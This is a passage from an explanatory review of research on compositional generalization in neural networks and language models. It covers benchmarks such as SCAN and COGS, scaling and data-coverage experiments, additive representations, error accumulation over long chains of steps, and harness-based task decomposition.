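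Lake and Baroni also applied meta-learning to the older benchmarks by shuffling the meanings of words during training. The same transformer with ordinary training failed on 99.3% of the "jump" commands, and meta-learning reduced this to 0.2%. On the lexical cases of COGS, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9%. But the network failed on every command in SCAN's length split and every sentence in the three structural cases of COGS. They explain that meta-learning helps when a new task resembles those the network has practised, but not with kinds of novelty it has never practised.

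This is good evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that the architecture does not guarantee systematicity, since the same transformer fails without this training. Lake and Baroni agree that the systematicity came from the training data. They also accept that no child learns by practising on thousands of artificial grammars, so people may acquire the ability in a different way.

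### Have the models seen the test before?

A compositional split works only if its designers control everything the network has learned from. They have this control when a network starts with random parameters, but a large language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, in which "hedgehog" is often the object of a verb. Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky raised this objection in 2022. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing the key words with ones that had not appeared in pretraining, the initial training on general text. The accuracy of pretrained models fell drastically, while networks without pretraining did as well as before. Evidently, the pretrained models' earlier scores were partly due to familiarity with the words.

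Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on code, also did much better than networks trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered scores. Code contains English words, but a model trained on other languages would have met few of them, so familiarity with the words does not fully explain the gains. Pretraining on language or code seems to teach something about structured sequences that carries over to new vocabulary.

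New words also leave part of the problem unsolved. SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on the test questions and answers. One control is to generate a new language for each test, as Lake and Baroni did in 2023. Another is to withhold no examples and ask the model to state the rule.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, took the second approach. They gave models all sixteen examples of a small task and asked for a program that reproduces them. Each example pairs a four-letter string with a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Every letter has two possible values and controls four cells of the grid. A program that builds the grid letter by letter needs only eight entries, one for each value of each letter, while one that doesn't may have to list all sixteen grids. Scores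 run from 0, for a program that lists everything or makes many errors, to 100, for the most compact correct program.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled one row, but no model scored above 10 when the four cells were scattered at random, although the examples contained the same information. The four models that received the rules in plain words wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time, so programming skill was not the obstacle. Xu and colleagues also gave models eight of the examples and asked them to fill in missing grids. With each letter controlling a column, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% of these right, but its programs scored 0. Across models the two measures were not significantly correlated, so correct outputs are weak evidence that a model can state the rule behind them. A program that lists all sixteen grids is still correct, so a model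 that writes one may be able to state the rule but have chosen an easier method. Most of the models date from early 2025 or before.

### Reinforcement learning and adjectives

Most of the training described so far rewards a network for predicting each piece of the correct answer in turn. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* tests whether rewarding whole answers works better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model is trained by reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each training example. In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The table shows accuracies in per cent for two models from 2024, using the better of two scoring schemes for each test.

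| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 7B, with reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 81.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but mostly by a few points. Its largest gain, on the length split with Llama, nearly disappears when the model gets ten attempts at each command. At least one of the ten was correct for 24.4% of commands with reinforcement learning and 23.8% without it. The training mainly raised the chance that the model's first attempt would be a correct answer it could already produce.

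CFQ scores have risen from under 20% with earlier networks to about 80%. Plain fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of this gain, so the likely cause is pretraining, which may have included similar material. However, on "turn left", both models did worse than Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network of 2018, which was thousands of times smaller.

Ordinary phrases offer a test closer to what language models do every day. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested how models with 2 to 14 billion parameters combine adjectives with nouns. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Someone who sets a new record has set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Similarly, a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not. Increasing a model's size or training it to follow instructions often made its answers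 worse. On the questions about records and thieves, instruction training reduced the score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 78 to 18 out of 100.

Dhar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal states. The classifiers did better than chance for every model and were much steadier than the models' own answers. The researchers conclude that the models represent how the meanings combine but do not reliably use this information when they answer. They acknowledge that a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

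A simpler possible explanation for the unstable answers is that instruction training changed some models' default answer without changing how well they combine meanings. Three of the twelve models scored exactly 78.49 on the questions about records and thieves, and five scored exactly 33.33 on the questions about cars and elephants. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced yes-or-no test would score 33.33 on this measure.

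### Which tests still separate models

SCAN's random and new-verb splits no longer distinguish between good training methods, since the best methods get nearly everything right. COGS still does, but its overall score combines lexical and structural cases. A model that solved all 18 lexical cases and none of the structural ones would score 86%, and the scores of 81% in 2021 and 84% in 2026 are both lower than that. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites results for models similar in size to its own, which scored about 90% on lexical cases and almost zero on structural ones.

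Researchers still disagree about how much of the structural failure is about meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the formulas COGS requires greatly affect accuracy, so a network might understand a sentence and still get the notation wrong. Kim and Linzen had checked for one such problem, the right structure with wrong numbers, and found it in only 0.5% of the errors on deeply nested sentences. In 90% of the errors, the network stopped too early. A version of COGS with simpler formulas raises structural accuracy to only about 10%. The notation causes some of the difficulty, but most of it seems to have other causes.

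The two models from 2024 scored between 74% and 92% on the maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, which also leaves room for improvement. Scores on SCAN's length split now depend mainly on how a model produces its answer. Models that give the whole answer at once still fail most of the split, while a 2022 model that worked in small steps got nearly all of it right.

None of these tests is well suited to the leading systems of late 2026, which are far more capable than the models tested. Such a system could probably solve SCAN by writing a short program, and its training data may have included the answers. Newly generated languages keep the answers out of the training data and allow a direct comparison with people learning the same language for the first time.

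## How scale and training coverage affect recombination

Lake and Baroni's network failed on "jump twice" after training that never combined "jump" with any other word. The failure could come from a weakness of neural networks or from too little variety in the training. To find out which, researchers train ordinary networks from scratch on tasks whose parts they control, and separately vary the amount of data, its variety and the size of the network.

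### Building tasks from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built their tasks from random modules. Each module is a grid of numbers that sets how strongly each input affects each unit of a small network. To make a task, they pick up to K of the M available modules, multiply each by a factor between 0.5 and 1, and add the grids together. The small network with these combined weights then gives the right answers for the task:

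y = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖΘₖx)

Here x is a list of 16 input numbers, Θₖ is the k-th module, and zₖ is its factor, which is zero if the task doesn't use that module. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final grid of weights that all tasks share.

The learner is a separate network, a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It receives the inputs and a description of the task and must produce the right outputs. Nothing in its design reflects the modules. Redhardt and colleagues withheld from an eighth to more than 99% of the module combinations during training, then tested the network on those.

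Performance on the withheld combinations improved as the number of tasks grew, whether the extra tasks came from more modules, more modules per task or a smaller withheld share. As the number of possible tasks grew, the network needed to train on more of them but on a smaller share of the total. Adding units or layers also helped when there was enough data, even though a larger network has more room to memorise its training tasks.

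A theorem helps explain why size need not lead to memorising. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron can reproduce all the tasks in such a family, with an error of at most ε, using a number of units that grows no faster than 1/√ε + M. The proof constructs the network. Its first layer adds up the chosen modules, which takes a number of units proportional to M. The network must then multiply the combined weights by the inputs, and it can do this through the identity

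ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

because a ReLU network can approximate a square with short straight lines. With n lines between 0 and 1, the largest error is 1/(4n²), so ten times as many lines make the error a hundred times smaller.

Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore only doubles the part of the network's size that depends on M. The number of different sets of six modules rises from 8,008 to 906,192, and a network that stored each set separately would have to grow accordingly. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. Redhardt and colleagues leave this question open, though in their experiments training evidently found solutions that worked. They got similar results with tasks in a simple grid world and with transformers, although transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons.

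### What the training data has to cover

The networks succeeded only if every module appeared in training and the modules were connected through shared tasks. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and modules 9 to 16 appear only with one another, a network may fit all the training tasks and still fail on tasks that mix the two groups.

A simpler example shows why no learner could be sure of succeeding there. Suppose the price of a toy is a value for its colour plus a value for its shape. In the training data, red and blue toys are always circles or squares, while green and yellow toys are always stars or triangles. Raising the values of red and blue by 1 and lowering those of circle and square by 1 would leave the price of every toy in the training data unchanged, but it would raise the predicted price of a red star by 1. Both sets of values fit the data, so the data doesn't determine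 the price of a red star.

Lake and Baroni's "jump" test breaks this condition in an extreme way.

How often each module appears also matters. Redhardt and colleagues found that making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance, but making a few especially rare lowered it noticeably. A network can memorise the handful of tasks that contain a rare module without learning what the module does.

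### Reading the parts from inside the network

Redhardt and colleagues also tested whether a linear decoder could recover a task's modules from the network's hidden activations, the activity of the units between input and output. The decoder predicts each module's factor from a weighted sum of these activations. Across networks trained on different amounts of data, the decoder's accuracy accounted for at least 94% of the variation in performance on withheld combinations.

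In one version, the network's task description contained only example inputs and outputs. A linear decoder could not recover the modules from these examples but could recover them well from the network's third layer, and the network did almost perfectly on new combinations. In another version, the description listed the modules directly. Networks that failed to generalise still lost this information in their deeper layers, so giving a network the parts separately is not enough to make it recombine them.

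The correlation is strong, but it does not prove that these networks succeed because they represent the parts linearly. It was also weaker in four commercial-scale image generators, where decoding accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success across prompts for images such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt.

### More images or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied networks that recognise two properties of an image, such as the colour and identity of a handwritten digit. Each property has n possible values, which gives n² combinations, and each value appears in k of them during training. With n = 3 and k = 2, a standard image network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen. On unseen combinations, its accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78%. Uselis and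 colleagues chose the best version of each network by its performance on the test, so these results are, if anything, too favourable to the networks.

Adding more combinations helped considerably. With four times as many images but no new combinations, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

However, that second experiment used only one combination per value. If every 0 is red, every 1 is green and every 2 is blue, no number of images can show whether the label "0" refers to the shape or the colour. The experiment shows that more images cannot make up for a lack of variety, but it provides little evidence about whether they help once there is some variety.

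In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide a better test. They trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw four shapes in eight colours. Spreading a fixed number of images over more shape-colour combinations raised accuracy on new combinations, even though it left fewer images of each training combination. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently raise accuracy.

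They also varied the number of shapes and colours. Accuracy on new combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours during training, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. This suggests that the number of different parts each part is paired with during training may matter more than the share of all possible combinations covered.

That would explain an apparent conflict between the two earlier studies. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of their datasets only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues could withhold most combinations from training. In a small grid, a quarter of the combinations may pair each value with only one or two others. With 32 modules and six per task, 1% of the combinations would still include each module in about 1,700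 tasks. Choosing the combinations well can also reduce the share needed. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports 78.2% success on unseen tasks after training on a well-chosen quarter of 64 tasks, nearly the same as the overall rate after training on all 64.

Training on more of the possible combinations did not always help. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with number, a model trained on 75% of the combinations produced the right shape only 10% of the time and the right number 46% of the time, mostly because it drew objects that touched and merged. More data also did not help with values outside the training range. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels failed at 27 pixels and above, and training on eight times as many images did not extend its range by more than the normal variation between runs.

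### How 28 combinations can fix 1,000

The networks that generalised best in the experiments by Uselis and colleagues had largely additive representations. In an additive representation, the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square. A network with this kind of representation can generalise to new combinations from few examples.

Suppose objects come in ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes, which makes 1,000 combinations. Each coordinate of an object's vector is then a sum of three numbers, one for its shape, one for its colour and one for its size. Only 28 of these 30 numbers are free, because adding 1 to every shape's number and subtracting 1 from every colour's leaves all the sums unchanged, and the same is true for shapes and sizes. So 28 well-chosen combinations are enough to determine the vectors of all 1,000.

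We can choose the combinations by starting with a small red circle. Nine more objects differ from it only in shape, nine only in colour and nine only in size. Suppose one coordinate is 5 for the small red circle, 7 for a small red star, 4 for a small blue circle and 8 for a large red circle. Changing to a star adds 2, changing to blue subtracts 1 and changing to large adds 3. A large blue star must therefore have the value 5 + 2 − 1 + 3 = 9, though we have never seen one. In general, k properties with n values each require 1 + k(n − 1) combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives this formula.

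Badly chosen combinations can leave the code undetermined even when there are many more of them. Suppose the first five shapes appear only in the first five colours, and the other five shapes only in the other five colours, but everything appears in all ten sizes. There are then 500 combinations, and each shape, colour and size appears in 50 of them. But as with the toys, we could add a number to the values of the first five shapes and subtract it from those of the first five colours without changing any sum in the data.

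In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) prove exactly which new combinations a related kind of additive model can generalise to. These are the weighted sums of combinations from training, with weights that add up to 1. For example, a waterbird on land is a waterbird on water, minus a landbird on water, plus a landbird on land.

Uselis and colleagues prove a similar result for two properties. If a network's features are already additive, and the vectors for the values are as independent as the additive structure allows, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets all the remaining combinations right. With ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

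The proof assumes an additive code and does not explain how a network acquires one. In the experiments, networks needed far more than two combinations per value to do so. When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, the networks' features did not reliably reveal the two properties. At moderate coverage the properties were easy to read, but the features became strongly additive only above about 75%. So 28 combinations are enough for a learner that already has an additive code, but a network trained from scratch may need hundreds.

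Pretraining on large collections of images supplies part of such a code. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, trained to match images to captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. With only two combinations per value, the best model recognised some properties with over 90% accuracy in every dataset, but none was perfect. In the 2026 paper, the team found that sums of separate parts accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in such models' representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive representations also did better on new combinations.

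They argue there that the additive form is necessary, and that changes in one property must be at right angles to changes in another. Smolensky's simpler read-out needed right angles for a similar reason. Without them, reading one part also picks up some of another. Their proof assumes linear classifiers, a standard training method, and predictions that stay the same whichever suitable set of combinations the classifier was trained on. The conclusion might not apply to a system that reads its representations in a more complicated way.

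### When adding up fails

An additive model cannot solve some tasks, such as deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another. An additive model gives each item one number for appearing first (A₁) and another for appearing second (A₂), and outputs "same" when the pair's two numbers add up to more than some threshold. For the right answers, A₁ + B₂ and D₁ + E₂ must be above the threshold, while A₁ + E₂ and D₁ + B₂ must be below it. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same combined total as the last two.

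Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove that kernel models, a large class of models that keep their internal features fixed and learn only how to weigh them, are limited in how they can recombine familiar items. They can memorise the right answer for every training pair, but on a new pair they can only add up a value for each item. They therefore cannot infer that A and C belong together from examples in which A goes with B and B with C.

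Other tasks need values for pairs of parts instead of single parts. "Small", for instance, implies a different size for an elephant than for a mouse. A model can handle such tasks by adding up values for pairs, but only if its training data covers the relevant pairs, and there are many more pairs than parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that even on tasks a model can solve by adding, networks may partly memorise their training examples or rely on accidental correlations in them.

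Networks that learn their own features are not always limited in this way. In the work of Redhardt and colleagues, networks learned tasks in which the modules' weights are additive but the ReLU step makes the outputs non-additive.

### Same function, different steps

Two other studies use tasks in which each step uses the result of the previous one. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) asked whether apparently new combinations are really new. Their tasks apply functions to short strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences sometimes do the same thing. For example, sorting the letters before finding the most frequent one gives the same result as sorting afterward. A model that has learned one of these sequences can get the other right without combining anything.

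Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and it explained most of the success of transformers trained to give only the final answer. These models got 70% of answers right when every new sequence had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did. On tasks built from random lookup tables, where no two sequences were equivalent, they got every new sequence wrong, even those with only two steps. Models trained to write out each intermediate result remained nearly perfect when the new sequences were as long as those in training.

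Both kinds of model did worse as module coverage shifted, meaning that functions appeared in different positions or next to different neighbours than in training. Pruthi and colleagues tested how well a language model, Llama3-8B, predicted program outputs. Further training helped far more when it included other programs that computed the same function as the test programs, although the researchers could not control for every other difference between real programs.

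Equivalence cannot explain the success Redhardt and colleagues report, because their definition requires every combination to produce a different task. The two sets of results more likely differ because Redhardt and colleagues' modules act together, while Pruthi and colleagues' functions act one after another, so a model that gives only the final answer has to carry out every step internally.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, examined how well a model can generalize by substituting input fragments that have given the same results. For example, someone who notices that "the author of Hamlet" and "the author of Macbeth" have the same birthplace could guess that they also have the same date of death. In the main task, a random table turns two symbols into an intermediate result, and a second table combines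 that result with a third symbol. With 10,000 training examples, such substitutions could in principle solve every test item. One supporting example was enough in principle to justify a substitution, but in practice the model needed more, and its accuracy depended strongly on how many there were.

In the experiments, the number of examples needed for near-perfect accuracy grew roughly as n^2.26, where n is the number of symbols. This exponent is within the range that the theory predicts. Doubling the number of symbols thus required about 4.8 times as many examples, while the number of possible inputs rose eightfold. Larger models did not slow this growth, as the exponent stayed the same for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

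Chang and colleagues found that recombination is harder when one symbol affects the answer in two ways. Suppose a traveller's nationality and purpose determine the type of visa, and the fee depends on both the visa type and the nationality. Two travellers who need the same type of visa may then pay different fees. On a task with this structure, the models did not reliably handle new combinations even when training included about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible ones. After very long training, they reached 96% accuracy but still had no single internal representation of the intermediate result. Having the models write out the intermediate result helped but did not fully solve the problem.

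Chang and colleagues used random tables to rule out every method except substitution. Real language has regularities that may allow other methods, such as using the same fact at different steps.

### Does this count as success by scale alone?

Redhardt and colleagues trained networks with no built-in symbols and no special training signal. The networks improved with more tasks and more units, which fits the definition of scale alone. This is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary networks need a special architecture to learn to recombine. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection still applies, because the same networks fail when training covers the wrong combinations.

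But "more data" can mean more examples of familiar combinations or examples of new ones, and it is mostly the new ones that help. When tasks are sampled evenly, as in many of these experiments, collecting more data also adds new combinations, so it seems fair to credit scale. If someone has to identify and add the missing combinations, the success depends partly on that person's knowledge of the parts.

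Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images with captions, and found that most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never appeared, including plausible ones such as "melted apple". More data fills such gaps, but slowly. A pairing that occurs in one caption in a billion has about a one in three chance of appearing among 400 million captions. Four times as many captions would raise the chance to about 80%, but most of the additional captions would repeat common pairings.

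We do not know whether natural text covers enough combinations. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process that generates real data is mostly unknown, so we cannot list its parts and check which combinations are missing. Common words appear with so many other words that they probably meet the coverage condition easily. Coverage is more doubtful for rare words and for meanings that depend on particular word pairs. Chang and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to handle rare combinations in practice, because too few examples support the necessary substitutions.

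If coverage is the main obstacle, models should make most of their mistakes where the training data contains little relevant text, and these mistakes should become less common as the data grows more varied. Mistakes on combinations of common words in common constructions would need another explanation, such as the number of steps involved or one word affecting the answer in several ways.

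## Long chains of dependent steps

A system may know every part of a task and still fail because the task has many steps, each using the result of the one before. In long multiplication, for example, one wrong digit near the start makes the answer wrong even if every later step is correct.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any mistake ruins the result. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time; at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls below half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%, so making errors ten times rarer allows a chain about ten times as long. An improvement that barely changes scores on single-step tests can therefore greatly raise the success rate on long tasks.

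The formula assumes that nobody catches mistakes. Suppose a checker finds nine in ten wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the system redoes each rejected step until it passes. The error rate then falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, which raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The check can also come later, as when a programmer runs the finished code, sees it crash, and goes back to a mistake made hours earlier.

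Independence is also a strong assumption, because success on long tasks depends on where errors fall as well as how common they are. Two systems could each attempt 100 problems of 100 steps and get 99% of the steps right. If the first system makes all its errors on one problem, it solves 99 of the 100. If the second gets only the last step of each problem wrong, it solves none.

### Multiplication, paired facts and puzzles

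*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on multiplication problems of increasing size. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit problems right, but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication examples, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones.

To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results and looked for pieces of the graph in the training data. Pieces of calculations the models got right appeared there more often than pieces of those they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments they had seen before, without learning the general procedure. The evidence also fits a less drastic explanation, that the models had learned the operations imperfectly and did better on those that appeared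 more often in training.

Press and colleagues (2022) studied much shorter chains in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. A model might correctly answer that Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's calling code is 52, yet fail to give the calling code of the country where Kahlo was born. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it can answer both parts separately. For GPT-3 the gap was about 40%, and it did not shrink in larger versions, which recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. Prompting a model to write out and answer the intermediate question narrowed the gap, so much of the difficulty lay in combining the facts without writing out the steps.

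In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested several models trained to reason in writing on puzzles whose size could be varied. It reported that accuracy fell to zero once a puzzle was large enough, and that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached that point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. If errors are independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move has only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 right.

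Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that a full list of moves could exceed the limit on a model's output, and that models could instead write a short program to produce the moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, but the test still counted models as failing them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only solvable river crossings, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could give the moves in stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so output limits did not fully explain the difficulty.

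All these results concern models that newer ones have since overtaken.

### Training on single skills or on whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that has practised each skill separately can combine them. They describe a task as a dependency graph, in which each node is one use of a skill and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the output of the first. Most of their tasks involve inserting and deleting items in data structures, the simplest of which is an ordered list. For example, a model might start with [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. Positions are counted from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

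The graphs have three levels of complexity:

- **One skill, repeated.** The model makes a series of insertions. The only added difficulty is staying correct for longer.
- **Different skills in sequence.** Insertions and deletions alternate at random, so the model also has to apply one skill to the output of another.
- **Branches that merge.** The model works on parts of the problem separately and then combines the results. To find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in 2, −1, 3, −5, it can summarise each half and merge the summaries. The best run, 2 − 1 + 3 = 4, crosses the middle, so the merge needs details from both halves, including some that the model wrote down much earlier.

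He and colleagues trained copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. Some copies were trained on single operations and others on whole sequences. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally preserved or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations helped a little on sequences that repeated one skill, but hardly at all on sequences that alternated between skills, and the more often a task switched between insertion and deletion, the worse the model did. The difference was largest on the merging tasks, where all the models were nearly perfect on single operations. As the problems grew, the accuracy of models trained only on single operations fell to almost zero on full tasks. Models trained on full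 tasks did much better, though their accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

Both groups trained for the same number of steps, so the models that practised sequences carried out more operations in total. This extra practice could explain some of the difference on the easier levels, but it is unlikely to explain the difference on the merging tasks, where accuracy on single operations was already close to its maximum.

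He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a limit on how often a model can fail at a combined task, given how well it does on single operations:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error rate on the single operations in training, and C measures how badly those operations represent the situations that arise in the full task. To calculate C, we divide the average number of times each situation arises in a run without mistakes by that situation's share of the training data, then take the largest ratio.

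If the training matches a ten-step task perfectly, C is 10, and a model with an error rate of 1% fails at most 10% of the time. But suppose one situation, such as deleting an item from a list that earlier steps have just rearranged, arises once in every task and makes up only 1% of the training. C is then at least 100, and the limit allows failure every time. A model with an error rate of 1% could fail that often by making all its errors in that situation. Training therefore needs to cover situations, just as it needs to cover pairs of words or modules. Merging tasks are also harder because the model may have several operations it could do next. If it trains on one operation at a time, it never faces that choice, so even a perfect score in training doesn't guarantee success on these tasks.

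Going from whole tasks to single operations is easier. The first step of a sequence is a single operation. If a mistake there always ruins the answer, a model that fails 5% of sequences can get at most 5% of first steps wrong. This bound applies only to the kinds of operation that appear as first steps in training.

When the model learned to imitate worked solutions, it did well on lengths it had practised but much worse on longer problems. It handled longer problems better when trained with reinforcement learning. Sequence training gave only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills, such as storing points in several dimensions. The same asymmetry appeared in a small trial with requests that require one or several calls to software tools.

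Most of the experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the others used models with 7 and 8 billion. He and colleagues deliberately excluded models already heavily trained in reasoning. Their results are good evidence about what reasoning training should contain, but they do not measure how reliably the largest models of late 2026 combine skills.

### Dividing a task into familiar pieces

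Training on whole tasks becomes expensive as the tasks get longer, but a harness can avoid some of that expense by dividing a long task into pieces the model already handles well. An ordinary agent harness adds each action and its result to the model's input, which after many steps may look unlike anything in training. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) instead train models in a harness that keeps the long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that splits the text, sends each piece to a fresh model call, and combines the answers.

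To count the spam in a collection of messages, for example, the code could send them out in batches of twenty and add up the results. Ten times as many messages would need ten times as many calls, but each call would still handle twenty messages, and the main program would hardly change. Zhang and colleagues call the process "locally in-distribution" when every call receives a familiar kind of input, even though the task as a whole is new. They call this type of harness a Recursive Language Model because a model's code can call further models.

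Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on longer versions, with length measured in tokens.

| Test | Training length | Test length | Times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 64 |
| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
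| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 |

Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but struggled with the long ones. With the recursive harness, its scores on short and long tasks rose together. Other harnesses did well where a program could solve the whole problem, as on GraphWalks, which involves following links through a network. They did less well on OOLONG, where the system has to judge the meaning of many short passages. With one of these harnesses, the model had learned shortcuts, such as reading a fixed part of the data, that worked only while the data was short.

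A longer text does not always require a longer chain of dependent steps. On OOLONG, the system can label passages separately, and one wrong label may change a total only slightly without affecting later labels. Most of these tests therefore show that a system can repeat a learned procedure many more times, which is a kind of productivity, but they test less well whether it can complete a chain in which every step depends on the last.

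Zhang and colleagues tested such a chain more directly by joining four tasks and giving the model each one only after it had solved the one before. They chose the tasks from 87 that their trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. If successes were independent, the model should have completed about 0.975⁴ ≈ 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. Some of the shortfall may come from selecting tasks the model had already done well on, since some of those successes were probably lucky. But text from earlier tasks also built up in the model's input, and the model completed 77.5% of the chains after further training taught it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness. Without that training, a hint to do this lowered the rate to 47.2%.

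The training carried over to other subjects if the tasks had the same structure. For instance, training on questions that required sorting short passages by topic helped the model detect spam. The training carried over less well to eight harder tests with different structures. Training on the short tasks raised the average score on those tests from 46.1 to only 48.5 for Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model than the one in the length tests.

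A more targeted method produced a larger gain, to 58.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples of each test, worked out a way to divide the problem, and created artificial tasks that rewarded the same approach. Zhang and colleagues then trained RLM-27B on these tasks. Much of the decomposition therefore came from another model that had seen examples of each test. The experiment shows that a model can learn useful ways to divide problems, but it is weaker evidence that the model could discover them on its own.

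### Building harder lessons from easier answers

A model could also use the parts it can solve to create its own training data. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models solve small problems, joined the answers into solutions for larger problems, and trained the models to produce those solutions directly. They then used the larger problems as material for the next round. Their controlled experiments used networks with only 14.2 million parameters.

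In one task, Shin and colleagues had the network find a route through a grid of rooms joined by corridors. A route through two rooms consisted of the route through the first, the moves along the corridor and the route through the second. Over twelve rounds, the network progressed from solving single rooms to solving grids of up to 13 rooms. Training it on its own attempts at the larger grids brought little or no such improvement.

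Starting accuracy mattered a great deal. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. By the formula, solving the rooms one after another at these starting accuracies would give averages of about 96% and 25%. Both networks did worse, presumably because they learned from wrong routes that had entered the training data.

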